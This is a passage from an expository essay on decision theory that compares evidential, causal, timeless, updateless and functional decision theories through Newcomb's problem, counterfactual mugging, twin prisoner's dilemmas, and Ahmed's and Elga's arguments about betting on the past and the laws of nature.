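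Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that they think escapes Eells's defence. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher will send a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay on getting the message, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the agent gets the message, which explains all this, it knows that it will lose $100 million if it pays, because there is then no scandal, and $150 million if it refuses, because there is then a scandal. The EDT agent therefore pays.

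Paying does not prevent the scandal, and an agent disposed to pay loses far more on average than one disposed to refuse. An agent that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An agent that would pay gets it whenever there isn't one, and loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. Knowing its own cravings wouldn't help the agent, because the link between paying and good news comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages.

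CDT has awkward cases too. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* retells one called Death in Damascus, in which Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. His book, written in advance, lists where each person will die. You can spend a peaceful evening in Damascus or flee overnight to Aleppo. Suppose survival is worth 1,000, the peaceful evening is worth 1, and q is your probability that the book lists Damascus. By CDT, staying is worth 1 + 1,000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000q, so you should flee if q is above 50.05%. But the surer you are that you will flee, the more likely it is that the book lists Aleppo, in which case you should stay. A CDT agent can ignore its forecast of its own choice in Newcomb's problem, but here the forecast determines which action looks better, so CDT gives no stable answer. An EDT agent stays for the peaceful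 evening.

### Playing against a copy

Two identical deterministic machines sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Machine defects | 3 | 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, a CDT machine values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. It defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT machine regards its own cooperation as conclusive evidence of the copy's, compares 2 with 1, and cooperates. A TDT machine also compares 2 with 1, because a single computation produces both actions.

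The Innards CSA, which took one box like the TDT agent, defects here because nothing has scanned its circuitry and a hypothetical change to the wiring in one room would not change the wiring in the other. Salamon illustrated the difference with an opponent that wants only paperclips. An Innards CSA cooperates with this opponent only if having cooperative circuitry would physically cause the opponent to cooperate. A TDT agent may cooperate even if the two have no contact, as long as it thinks it sufficiently likely that both run the same algorithm.

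How far back the "innards" reach matters, however. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares two ways to intervene on the policy of a program that has a twin. One changes the physical result of compiling the source code on one machine, which leaves the twin unchanged. The other changes how that source code compiles everywhere, which changes both programs. McCarthy and Hayes found that what a person can do depends on where we separate the person from the rest of the world, and the same holds for what a CSA thinks it can bring about.

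Timing matters in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself and will soon be copied and face its copy. Before the copying, it chooses to rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both future players to cooperate and it prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences are the same, because rewriting itself would no longer cause the copy to do the same.

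Perfect copies are rare, but the same problem arises with imperfect ones. If the other player matches the agent's action with probability m, an EDT agent values cooperating at 2m and defecting at m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so it cooperates when m is above 75%. The calculation is less clear for a TDT agent, because the agent should count only the part of the correlation that comes from a shared computation. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that mirrors the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. They can draw the graph they want the agent to use, with one node for its algorithm and another for chance, but they have no general method for producing it.

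### Choosing a policy before looking

All the rules so far let the agent take its observations into account before it values its possible actions. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, makes this look like a mistake. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking you for the $100.

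By CDT and EDT, paying is now worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. Yet as *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, observes, followers of both theories would have agreed to pay if somebody had asked them before the toss. From that earlier standpoint the alternatives are policies. If the predictor makes no mistakes,

U(pay on tails) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

U(refuse on tails) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

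UDT agents pay, and the predictor needn't be very good for this to be the better policy. Being a payer costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a $10,000 prize on heads by more than one percentage point.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the rule that became UDT. He imagines an algorithm S that knows its own source code and treats the world as a program that calls S at various points. Given an input, S asks how the world program would run if S returned one output rather than another. It does this for every place where the program calls S with that input, including places inside a predictor's forecast. In its first form, S chose an output only for the input it had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version that scores whole policies:

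UDT: U(π) = Σₕ M(π, h) × u(h)

Here π is a policy, h is a complete history of the world, and M(π, h) is the probability of that history if the algorithm follows π. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest score and then answers any input x with π*(x).

Scoring whole policies helps when copies need to do different things. Suppose one copy of Bob hears the number 1 and another hears the number 2, and they earn money only if one takes the bridge and the other takes the ferry. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to favour either route. Choosing a complete policy, such as "bridge on 1, ferry on 2", sets both copies' routes at once.

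An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can give different actions for different observations. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A UDT agent that wants to predict each draw as well as possible picks the policy of reporting the proportion of red balls left. It gives 5/10 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, as an agent that updates would. The two agents act differently only when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

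*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more everyday example. Alice draws a high or low card, which she may show or keep hidden. If she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, so to keep a high card secret she has to hide low ones too, even though showing a low card seems harmless. The paper also points out a serious limit of UDT, which is that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation it might meet, and few agents come close to that.

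McAllister notes in passing that once the algorithm has stored π*, it no longer needs to calculate expected utility. It can read each action off the stored policy. A UDT agent is therefore a CSA while it selects its policy, and can then run as a look-up table. The distinction between CSAs and other systems may have to apply to a machine at a particular time, or to a machine together with the process that set it up.

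Whether to update is a separate choice from which node to vary. MacDermott and colleagues combine three ways of computing a would-value (conditioning on news, intervening on physical causes, and intervening on a computation) with updating or not updating, which gives six rules. They test the rules on a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that updates takes both boxes even when it sees the million. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent averages about $11,000. An agent with a policy of taking only the second box whenever it is full averages $990,010. All three updateless rules give this policy. Updateless CDT is one of them, but it still defects against its copy, so it behaves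 much like Salamon's Innards CSA.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is a later member of the timeless family. It varies the output of a computation, as TDT does, but doesn't update, so an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The rows below for the innards version and TDT assume that the agent updates on the coin before it chooses.

| Rule | Alternatives | What the would-value supposes | Newcomb's problem | Against a copy | Asked to pay on tails |
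|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (Actions CSA) | actions | the action, set by hand | two boxes, better by 1,000 | defects: 2p + 1 against 2p | refuses: 0 against −100 |
| EDT | actions | news that the agent took the action | one box: 990,000 against 11,000 | cooperates: 2 against 1 | refuses: 0 against −100 |
| Innards CSA | states of the circuitry | the circuitry, set by hand | one box: 990,000 against 11,000 | defects: 2p + 1 against 2p | refuses: 0 against −100 |
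| TDT (Algorithm-output CSA) | outputs of the algorithm | a different output wherever the algorithm runs | one box: 990,000 against 11,000 | cooperates: 2 against 1 | refuses: 0 against −100 |
| UDT | policies | the policy, judged before any observation | one box: 990,000 against 11,000 | cooperates: 2 against 1 | pays: 4,950 against 0 |

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers get rich, but reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. A one-boxer who leaves with a million could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can grant that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. On this view, the act of taking one box is still irrational because the contents are already settled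 when the agent chooses.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad decision rule. A predictor could pay only agents who choose the alphabetically first action because it comes first, and that would be no reason to adopt alphabetical decision theory. But Newcomb's predictor pays agents for what they do, regardless of how they decide. This seems right, since even the machine that reads its choice off a card collects the million.

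They also argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in a way that even a CDT agent can see. Given the chance, the agent would bind itself to take one box, as long as the commitment took effect before the prediction. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because the commitment wouldn't prevent cancer. So the two-boxer can't dismiss one-boxing merely by comparing it to giving up smoking.

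None of this shows that an agent already facing the boxes should take only one. *Functional Decision Theory* claims that FDT agents do at least as well as others in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) replies that a causal decision theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't change. The two sides are scoring different things. Taking both boxes always wins if we hold the contents fixed and score the act, but taking one box wins by a wide margin if we score the policy and let the predictor respond to it. Comparing who ends up richer can't settle which score measures rationality.

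### Blackmail and fathers

Schwarz thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations". Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who pays, and you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

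The example is less damaging than it looks, because the price is so low. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly targets 1% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs about $1. An FDT agent would therefore pay, and would refuse only if the blackmailer erred less than about once in a million cases. But Schwarz's complaint applies in full if the price is $100,000 and the error rate is still 1%. Refusing is then the better policy, and an FDT agent who is unlucky enough to be blackmailed anyway loses $1,000,000 to avoid paying $100,000.

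One reader replied that an agent facing the demand can't be sure of being real, because it may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that an agent who refuses very probably exists only there. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He also admitted that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from premises the other accepts.

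Schwarz's other main example is a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent in his position has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent does not and is better off. The example requires only one father and one son, so it doesn't matter that, as a reader objected, the story can't be true of every generation because somebody at the start of the line must have had children for some other reason.

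This case is harder for defenders of the timeless family of theories to dismiss than blackmail. The son's choice counts as settling his father's because the two run the same computation, and the same assumption lets a TDT machine cooperate with a copy it has no contact with. Anyone who accepts the cooperation but denies that the son's choice settles his father's needs a principled difference between a copy in the next room and a father thirty years ago.

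Schwarz also doubts that we need a new decision theory to get cooperative agents, because we could build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each machine in the dilemma above counts the other's payoff as equal to its own, cooperating is worth 4 rather than 3 when the copy cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 when it defects, so a CDT machine cooperates without any view about shared computations. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situations like that practically never arise. But his proposal changes what the agent wants, so it leaves open what a purely selfish agent should do against its copy.

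### Supposing that a computation gives a different answer

The timeless family has a more basic difficulty. If an algorithm returns "one box" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To value "both boxes", a TDT agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory theory of them as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

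Schwarz explains why it is a serious one. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction from it. In ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons this way, then on the supposition that its algorithm returns "both boxes", the opaque box is empty, and it also contains a million dollars, and it also contains a round square. The would-value could be any number. (Versions of UDT that search for proofs run into this problem directly.)

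Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the gap is technical and doesn't show that the idea is confused. Mathematicians can reason usefully about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That comparison helps more with an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own answer than with one that already knows which output it will return and still wants to know what the other would have led to.

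Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that most agents never face the problem. "My algorithm returns both boxes" is impossible only if "my algorithm" names one particular function. If it means whichever algorithm I happen to use, I am supposing only that I might have been a different sort of decision-maker, which is possible. This reading also suits people better, because they don't know which function describes their own decisions. An artificial agent that can read its own source code may need the stricter reading. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for such agents and points to several existing theories of counterpossibles, but leaves open which solution is best.

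He notes that on his looser reading, an FDT agent still takes one box, smokes despite the lesion, and stays in Damascus. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is less straightforward. If I had been a different sort of decision-maker, a predictor who studied me would have noticed. But a machine in another room would have been different too only if we assume it would still have been my copy. Without that assumption, the looser reading turns a TDT agent into something like an Innards CSA, which defects.

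Even an agent with a coherent way of supposing the impossible would need to learn which outcomes to expect under each supposition. MacDermott and colleagues compare how agents could learn this under each theory. An EDT agent can learn its would-values by watching what happens to similar agents who face the same decision. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns actions to such agents at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign whole decision rules instead. Nobody knows, even in principle, what experiment would show how the world changes when a computation has a different output. Soares and Fallenstein also ask how, in practice, an agent could recognise its own algorithm in another machine if it was written in a different programming language or disguised.

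MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT to avoid the problem, since it treats the agent's policy as evidence and needs only observed frequencies. It leads to the same choices as FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in the dilemma with a copy. The two theories seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

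## Options that the agent's own physics rules out

To value an option it won't take, a TDT agent has to suppose that a calculation has a different result from its actual one. Other CSAs face a similar problem once their model of the world contains enough physics. This was the last part of Salamon's puzzle. Suppose Bob's model contains deterministic laws L and a complete description S of the world at some moment last week, and that L and S together entail that Bob takes the bridge this morning (a₁). Bob still has to assign a value to taking the ferry (a₂), although L, S and a₂ cannot all be true.

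If Bob is an EDT agent, is certain of L and S, and has concluded from them that it won't take the ferry, it has to divide by zero to value the ferry. A little doubt avoids the division by zero but may not give a sensible answer. Suppose Bob allows one chance in a million that it will take the ferry, because its record of S might be wrong. If it does take the ferry, it should conclude that the record is wrong, perhaps because a memory chip is failing. Say the chip is failing in 80% of these cases, and a machine with a failing chip arrives on time only 10% of the time instead of 90%. Although the ferry itself hasn't changed, its chance of arriving on time falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, and its would-value falls from 52 to 0.26 × 100 + 0.74 × 20 − 40 = 0.8.

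A CDT agent sets a₂ directly and leaves S unchanged, so the altered model must violate L. Philosophers who use counterfactuals instead of graphs have to decide whether, if Bob had taken the ferry, the laws would have failed or last week would have been different. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces this conflict to logic. Bob controls neither the laws nor the past, so CDT ought to hold both fixed, but together they entail Bob's action, which CDT must let vary.

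A TDT agent can keep both L and S. It gives up the claim that they lead to the bridge, because working out what they lead to means running Bob's algorithm, and the agent is supposing that the algorithm returns "ferry". A UDT agent does the same for a whole policy. It hasn't taken S into account, so it needn't reconcile the policy with any particular past, but it still has to suppose that its algorithm returns something it doesn't actually return.

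### Three grades of self-knowledge

The severity of the problem depends on how much Bob knows about itself. If Bob knows only the laws, no option on its list conflicts with what it knows, because some past states lead to the bridge and others to the ferry, and Bob can't tell which kind it came from. People who believe in determinism are in this position. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) separates doubt about whether a theory is true from ignorance of what it predicts. Someone could be almost certain of a theory without knowing what it predicts they will do, because the prediction depends on initial conditions that nobody knows in enough detail.

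Now suppose Bob knows both the laws and its own state, but hasn't worked out what follows. The ferry conflicts with Bob's information, but Bob can't see the conflict until it has done the calculation. The calculation would be enormous, since Bob would have to trace its own circuits through the morning, including the circuits doing the tracing. Drescher mentions the same regress for Newcomb's predictor, who can simulate the agent only if the simulation doesn't have to simulate itself. He thinks this is partly why the box has to be opaque, so that the agent can't see the simulation's result. Until Bob has a result, it can reasonably give the ferry some probability and compare 66 with 52 as usual. Standard probability theory leaves out this stage because it describes an ideal agent that already believes everything its beliefs entail.

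The ferry stops being an option only once the prediction has been worked out. When Bob is certain of "I take the bridge", EDT can't assign a value to the ferry, and reasoning from "I take the ferry" leads to a contradiction in one step. But the prediction has to remain true after Bob learns it, and a machine built to defy forecasts would make it false. Even in a machine that doesn't defy forecasts, L and S may lead to the bridge only because Bob will compare 66 with 52. If Bob skips the comparison because it already knows the answer, a forecast based on the comparison no longer applies. A designer can avoid these problems by keeping any such forecast out of the part of Bob that computes would-values.

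Most of the cases below concern agents who know something about the laws or the past but do not have the worked-out prediction. Their options are still open to them, and they still disagree about what to do.

### Raising a hand for the sake of the past

Drescher imagines a deterministic universe and says that its total state at a moment has a certain property if the laws, applied to that state, specify that his right hand is up a billion years later. If he decides on a whim that he would like the state of the universe a billion years ago to have had this property, he only needs to raise his hand now. If he would rather it had lacked the property, he can keep his hand down.

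He claims to have as much choice about whether the ancient state had the property as about whether he raises his hand, which is just as unalterable in a deterministic universe. He doesn't claim to have changed or caused anything in the past. If he kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would make the same mistake as a fatalist who won't get out of the way of a car, and would fail to get what he wanted for no good reason.

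This argument is persuasive partly because the property is so odd. It is nominally about a state of the universe long ago, but the only interesting thing we can learn from it is what Drescher is doing now. Few people care whether that state had the property, but Arif Ahmed's examples attach money to such properties.

### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that someone offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes in determinism and knows the terms of the bets.

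| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | +$1 | −$10 |

If p is Suzie's probability for P, and her act makes no difference to P, the would-values are

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past did not determine her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before choosing. An EDT agent compares losing $1 with winning $1 and takes Bet 2. On a natural reading, so does a TDT agent. Tracing the laws forward from 10 million BC means running Suzie's decision procedure, so P depends on its output.

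Because P refers to "the actual laws", whether it is true in any imagined world depends only on that world's state in 10 million BC, even if the laws fail there later. Suzie is therefore betting purely on the distant past, which CDT requires her to hold fixed.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is a stronger objection to causal decision theory. Many people who have thought hard about Newcomb's problem take both boxes, but everybody he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. That included causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommended Bet 1. Suzie also need only be a determinist who thinks that she chooses freely, as many sensible people are. She doesn't have to believe in a superhuman predictor.

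One way to save CDT is to say that Suzie's act causes P to be true or false. According to the agency theory of causation, A causes B if the two stay correlated when a free agent controls A directly, as Suzie's hand and P do. Ahmed replies that every human action would then cause all the past events that determined it, and that any theory with this result is no longer about causation. This disagreement is partly verbal, since Drescher would say that Suzie has a choice about P without causing it, yet he and the agency theorist would both lower their hands.

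A causal decision theorist might instead reject determinism, or deny that a determined agent chooses freely. Ahmed answers with a version in which the past only makes Suzie's act likely. In this version, a proposition Q about the distant past is 20% likely to be true if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising it pays $3 if Q is true and −$1 if not, and lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and −$3 if not. According to CDT, raising is worth $2 more than lowering, whatever the probability of Q. But on average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

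### Small miracles and Betting on the Laws

CDT recommends Bet 1 only if the distant past would have been the same whichever bet Suzie took. David Lewis's account of counterfactuals implies that it would have been. To decide what would have happened if Suzie had acted differently, we consider worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that didn't in fact fire, and after that the world obeys our laws again. The miracle happens only in the imagined world, to start the supposed act with as little disturbance as possible, so Lewis isn't claiming that people can work miracles.

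This works well for ordinary decisions. Bob can imagine that one signal in its circuits flips just before the junction and that it then drives to the ferry landing. The timetable and the weather stay the same, and the ferry is worth 52. It runs into problems when the payoff depends on whether the laws hold.

Ahmed published such a case in 2013, and Elga retells it with some details changed in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and your evidence makes D more likely than not. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right.

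| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand: endorse D | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down: deny D | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that you should endorse D, but an agent that reasons with small miracles will deny it. Suppose D is 90% likely, and let r be your probability of raising your hand, which we can take to be the same whether or not D is true. If D is true and you are going to raise your hand, keeping it down would have required a miracle. D would then have been false, and your denial would have been correct, so both options pay 1. If D is true and you are going to keep your hand down, raising it would have required a miracle, and both options pay 0. If D is false, we can assume it would be false either way, so only denial pays. Adding these up gives

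U(endorse) = 0.9r

U(deny) = 0.9r + 0.1

Denying D comes out 0.1 ahead of endorsing it for every value of r, because endorsing D is never the better option in the cases where D is true. Ahmed had already noted the connection with Suzie's bets. If the past determined her to lower her hand, she could raise it only if a law failed, so Bet 1 wins $10 only in a world with a miracle. He concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that the laws of nature will fail in the next five minutes.

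### A different past

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents the underlying puzzle without any bets. Suppose determinism is true and you didn't blink a moment ago. Three principles seem right:

- If you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- If you had blinked, the laws would still have been true.
- If several things would have been true had you blinked, so would anything that follows from them.

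The past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink. So if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked.

We could accept the conclusion and say that counterfactuals break down in deterministic worlds. Dorr thinks this is implausible once we consider worlds that contain only dominoes or billiard balls, because we can say which dominoes would fall if we pushed the first one without knowing whether the world is deterministic. He is also reluctant to give up the third principle, closure. It may fail for infinite sets of premises and for impossible suppositions, since it is doubtful that everything would be true if I were a poached egg. Neither exception applies here, because blinking is possible and the deterministic theories worth taking seriously need only a finite number of laws.

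That leaves the past and the laws, and Dorr says the past would have been different. On this view, called backtracking, if you had blinked, the history of the universe would have been different all the way back. This is less strange than it sounds, since very small differences in the positions of particles long ago could lead to a different decision today. The rival view is also strange, because it implies that if you had blinked, our best physical theories would have been false.

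A causal decision theorist who reasons this way gives the answers Ahmed wants in both of his cases. In the first, if Suzie raised her hand, the past would have been such that P was false, so she takes Bet 2. In the second, the laws don't vary with your act, so you endorse D. Schwarz notes the first result in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*. Ahmed objects that a theory using backtracking counterfactuals no longer deserves to be called causal. That is a fair objection to the name, but the name needn't matter to an agent who wants to win the bet.

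There is a better objection. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, adapts Ahmed's examples so that you know what the initial conditions of the universe were. Call them c. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing breaks them, and someone offers you these bets:

| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
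| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet a. But a backtracker reasons that if you are going to take a, you will win $10, whereas if you had taken b, the initial conditions would not have been c and you would have won $11. If you are going to take b, you will win $1, and you would have won nothing by taking a. Bet b comes out $1 ahead in both cases, so the backtracker takes it and receives $1 instead of $10. Gallow shows that someone who believes in small miracles makes the same mistake if the bets are on whether a miracle occurs.

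Suzie knows that her act is determined but doesn't know what the past was like, whereas in Gallow's case you know the past but haven't worked out what it leads to. Backtracking works well for Suzie, who has no view about 10 million BC that it could upset, but badly for you, because it treats your knowledge of the past as something your choice could overturn. Dorr suspects that decisions like this are too outlandish for us to put much weight on our judgements about them. That may be true for people, but such decisions would be less outlandish for a machine whose designers had given it a detailed record of its own past state.

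### Elga's proof

Elga proves that no other meaning of "if I took this option" would let causal decision theorists avoid all these mistakes. In his second case, Newcomb on the Past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You receive M if H is true. You also receive T if you keep your hand down, whether or not H is true. With M at $1,000,000 and T at $1,000, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Nobody can now affect the world of 1900, so a causal decision theorist should keep their hand down and collect T.

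Elga then takes any theory that values an option by averaging over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that you choose it. EDT and the usual forms of CDT all do this. The letters below stand for these probabilities:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

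The zeros appear because D and the state of the world in 1900 together determine what you do. If D is true, H must be true when your hand is up and false when it is down.

In Betting on the Laws, endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so you should endorse only if

a > d + f

In Newcomb on the Past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. If keeping it down is to win however small T is compared with M, then

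a + b ≤ d

The first condition requires a to be greater than d, and the second requires a to be at most d. No way of supposing can satisfy both conditions, as long as the agent starts from the same probabilities and supposes in the same way in both cases.

Elga also shows, perhaps more strikingly, that an agent that insists neither H nor D depends on its choice cannot think any deterministic theory of this kind more likely than not, whatever the evidence. Keeping H fixed means that a + b = d, and keeping D fixed means that a = e. Since d + e + f = 1, it follows that 2a + b + f = 1, so a, which is now the probability of D, can be at most 50%.

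Elga favours CDT and doesn't choose which of his assumptions to drop. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can easily drop one of them, because they see nothing wrong with raising a hand for M. The proof is a problem for people who want to bet on the laws and also take both boxes.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow gives up closure, the principle that Dorr defends. His counterfactuals come from causal models of the kind Pearl uses. One model, for the bets on a miracle, has variables for your choice, whether a miracle occurs, and your winnings. Your choice has no causal influence on whether a miracle occurs, so to find out what would happen if you took b, we change the choice, leave "no miracle" fixed, and read off winnings of $1. A second model does the same for the initial conditions. In both cases, bet a pays $10 and bet b pays only $1.

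On this view, if you had taken b, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would still have been c, but it doesn't follow that you would have taken a. Gallow blocks this inference because he requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. The combination "initial conditions c, no miracle, bet b" is impossible, so the three variables don't belong in a single model.

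This describes how people reason fairly well, since nobody deciding whether to blink considers all of physics. A hard case is a bet whose payoff depends on both the laws and the past, such as a bet that either there is a miracle or the initial conditions were not c. The two simple models don't settle what such a bet would pay, and Gallow treats such combined conditionals separately. Holding the past fixed also doesn't seem to change Suzie's situation, in which Bet 1 is ahead by $9 and she is certain to lose $1.

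Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also blame the standard account of counterfactuals rather than CDT itself. On that account, deterministic laws are "modally fragile", meaning they would have been different if you had done otherwise. They suggest two repairs. The first adds impossible worlds to the account, so that an agent can consider acting differently while the past and the laws stay as they actually are. This resembles a TDT agent supposing that its algorithm returns a different output, and it needs the same kind of rule to keep the contradiction from spreading. The second describes the bet with rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every imagined world, so that, roughly, the payoff depends on whether the laws hold in the actual world rather than the imagined one. Elga thinks both repairs give up fairly basic assumptions and need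 alternative foundations.

Elga describes a separate proposal by the same two philosophers for bets on the past. It leaves out of the calculation any combination of act and circumstances that is inconsistent with the laws. In Suzie's table this removes the +$10 and the −$10, leaving a choice between −$1 and +$1, so she takes Bet 2. But Ahmed's version with Q shows how much this depends on strict determinism. If the laws only make some combinations unlikely, the proposal removes nothing, and CDT again recommends the bet that loses 20 cents on average. It would be strange if an agent ought to lower its hand when the past makes its act certain, but raise it when the past leaves the slightest doubt.

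In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. For Suzie, assuming that Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws means assuming that P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. But if Bob is certain of determinism, it is also certain that the only option compatible with the past and the laws is the one it takes. Assuming that an option is compatible with them then tells Bob as much as learning that it will take that option. Kment wants to agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem and with EDT about Ahmed's cases, so he has to explain why the assumption doesn't also favour taking one box.

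### Changing one's mind about what one will do

Fusco tries to escape Elga's proof by letting the agent's probabilities change during deliberation. In her main example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If s is your probability of going, then under CDT going is worth 15s dollars and staying is worth 10(1 − s). When s is 25%, staying looks better, because it is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But if you notice yourself setting off for the bus, s rises, and above 40% going looks better.

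The prizes can therefore affect what you expect yourself to do, and so what you think the predictor did. Elga's proof applies the same probabilities to both of his cases. Fusco replies that even if you start with the same probabilities in both, by the time you act you may be confident that you will raise your hand in Betting on the Laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the Past. She favours a rule that permits any act that still looks at least as good as the alternatives when you are nearly certain that you will do it.

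This answers the proof as Elga states it, but a change in confidence doesn't seem to be enough. If small miracles are allowed and D has a probability of 90%, endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 1, even when you are certain that you will endorse it. Elga's 50% limit also applies to whatever probabilities you end up with. To get both verdicts, Fusco's agent has to hold the laws fixed when the prize depends on the laws, and the past fixed when it depends on the past. Elga mentions this option and points out that nobody has specified in general how the supposition should vary with the decision. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different and thinks the answer doesn't affect what the agent should do, but the calculation suggests that it does. Her theory doesn't help Suzie either, since Bet 1 is worth $9 more at every level of confidence.

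She also reports a more drastic reply by the philosopher James Joyce. If D is true, one of your two apparent options is impossible, so you don't really have a decision to make, and decision theory can ignore the columns where D is true. In Betting on the Laws, this leaves only the column where D is false, so you should deny a theory that you think is 90% likely. Ahmed seems right to answer replies of this kind by saying that decision theory should apply to the decisions we actually face, even if the past turns out to have determined them.

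### What the physics constrains

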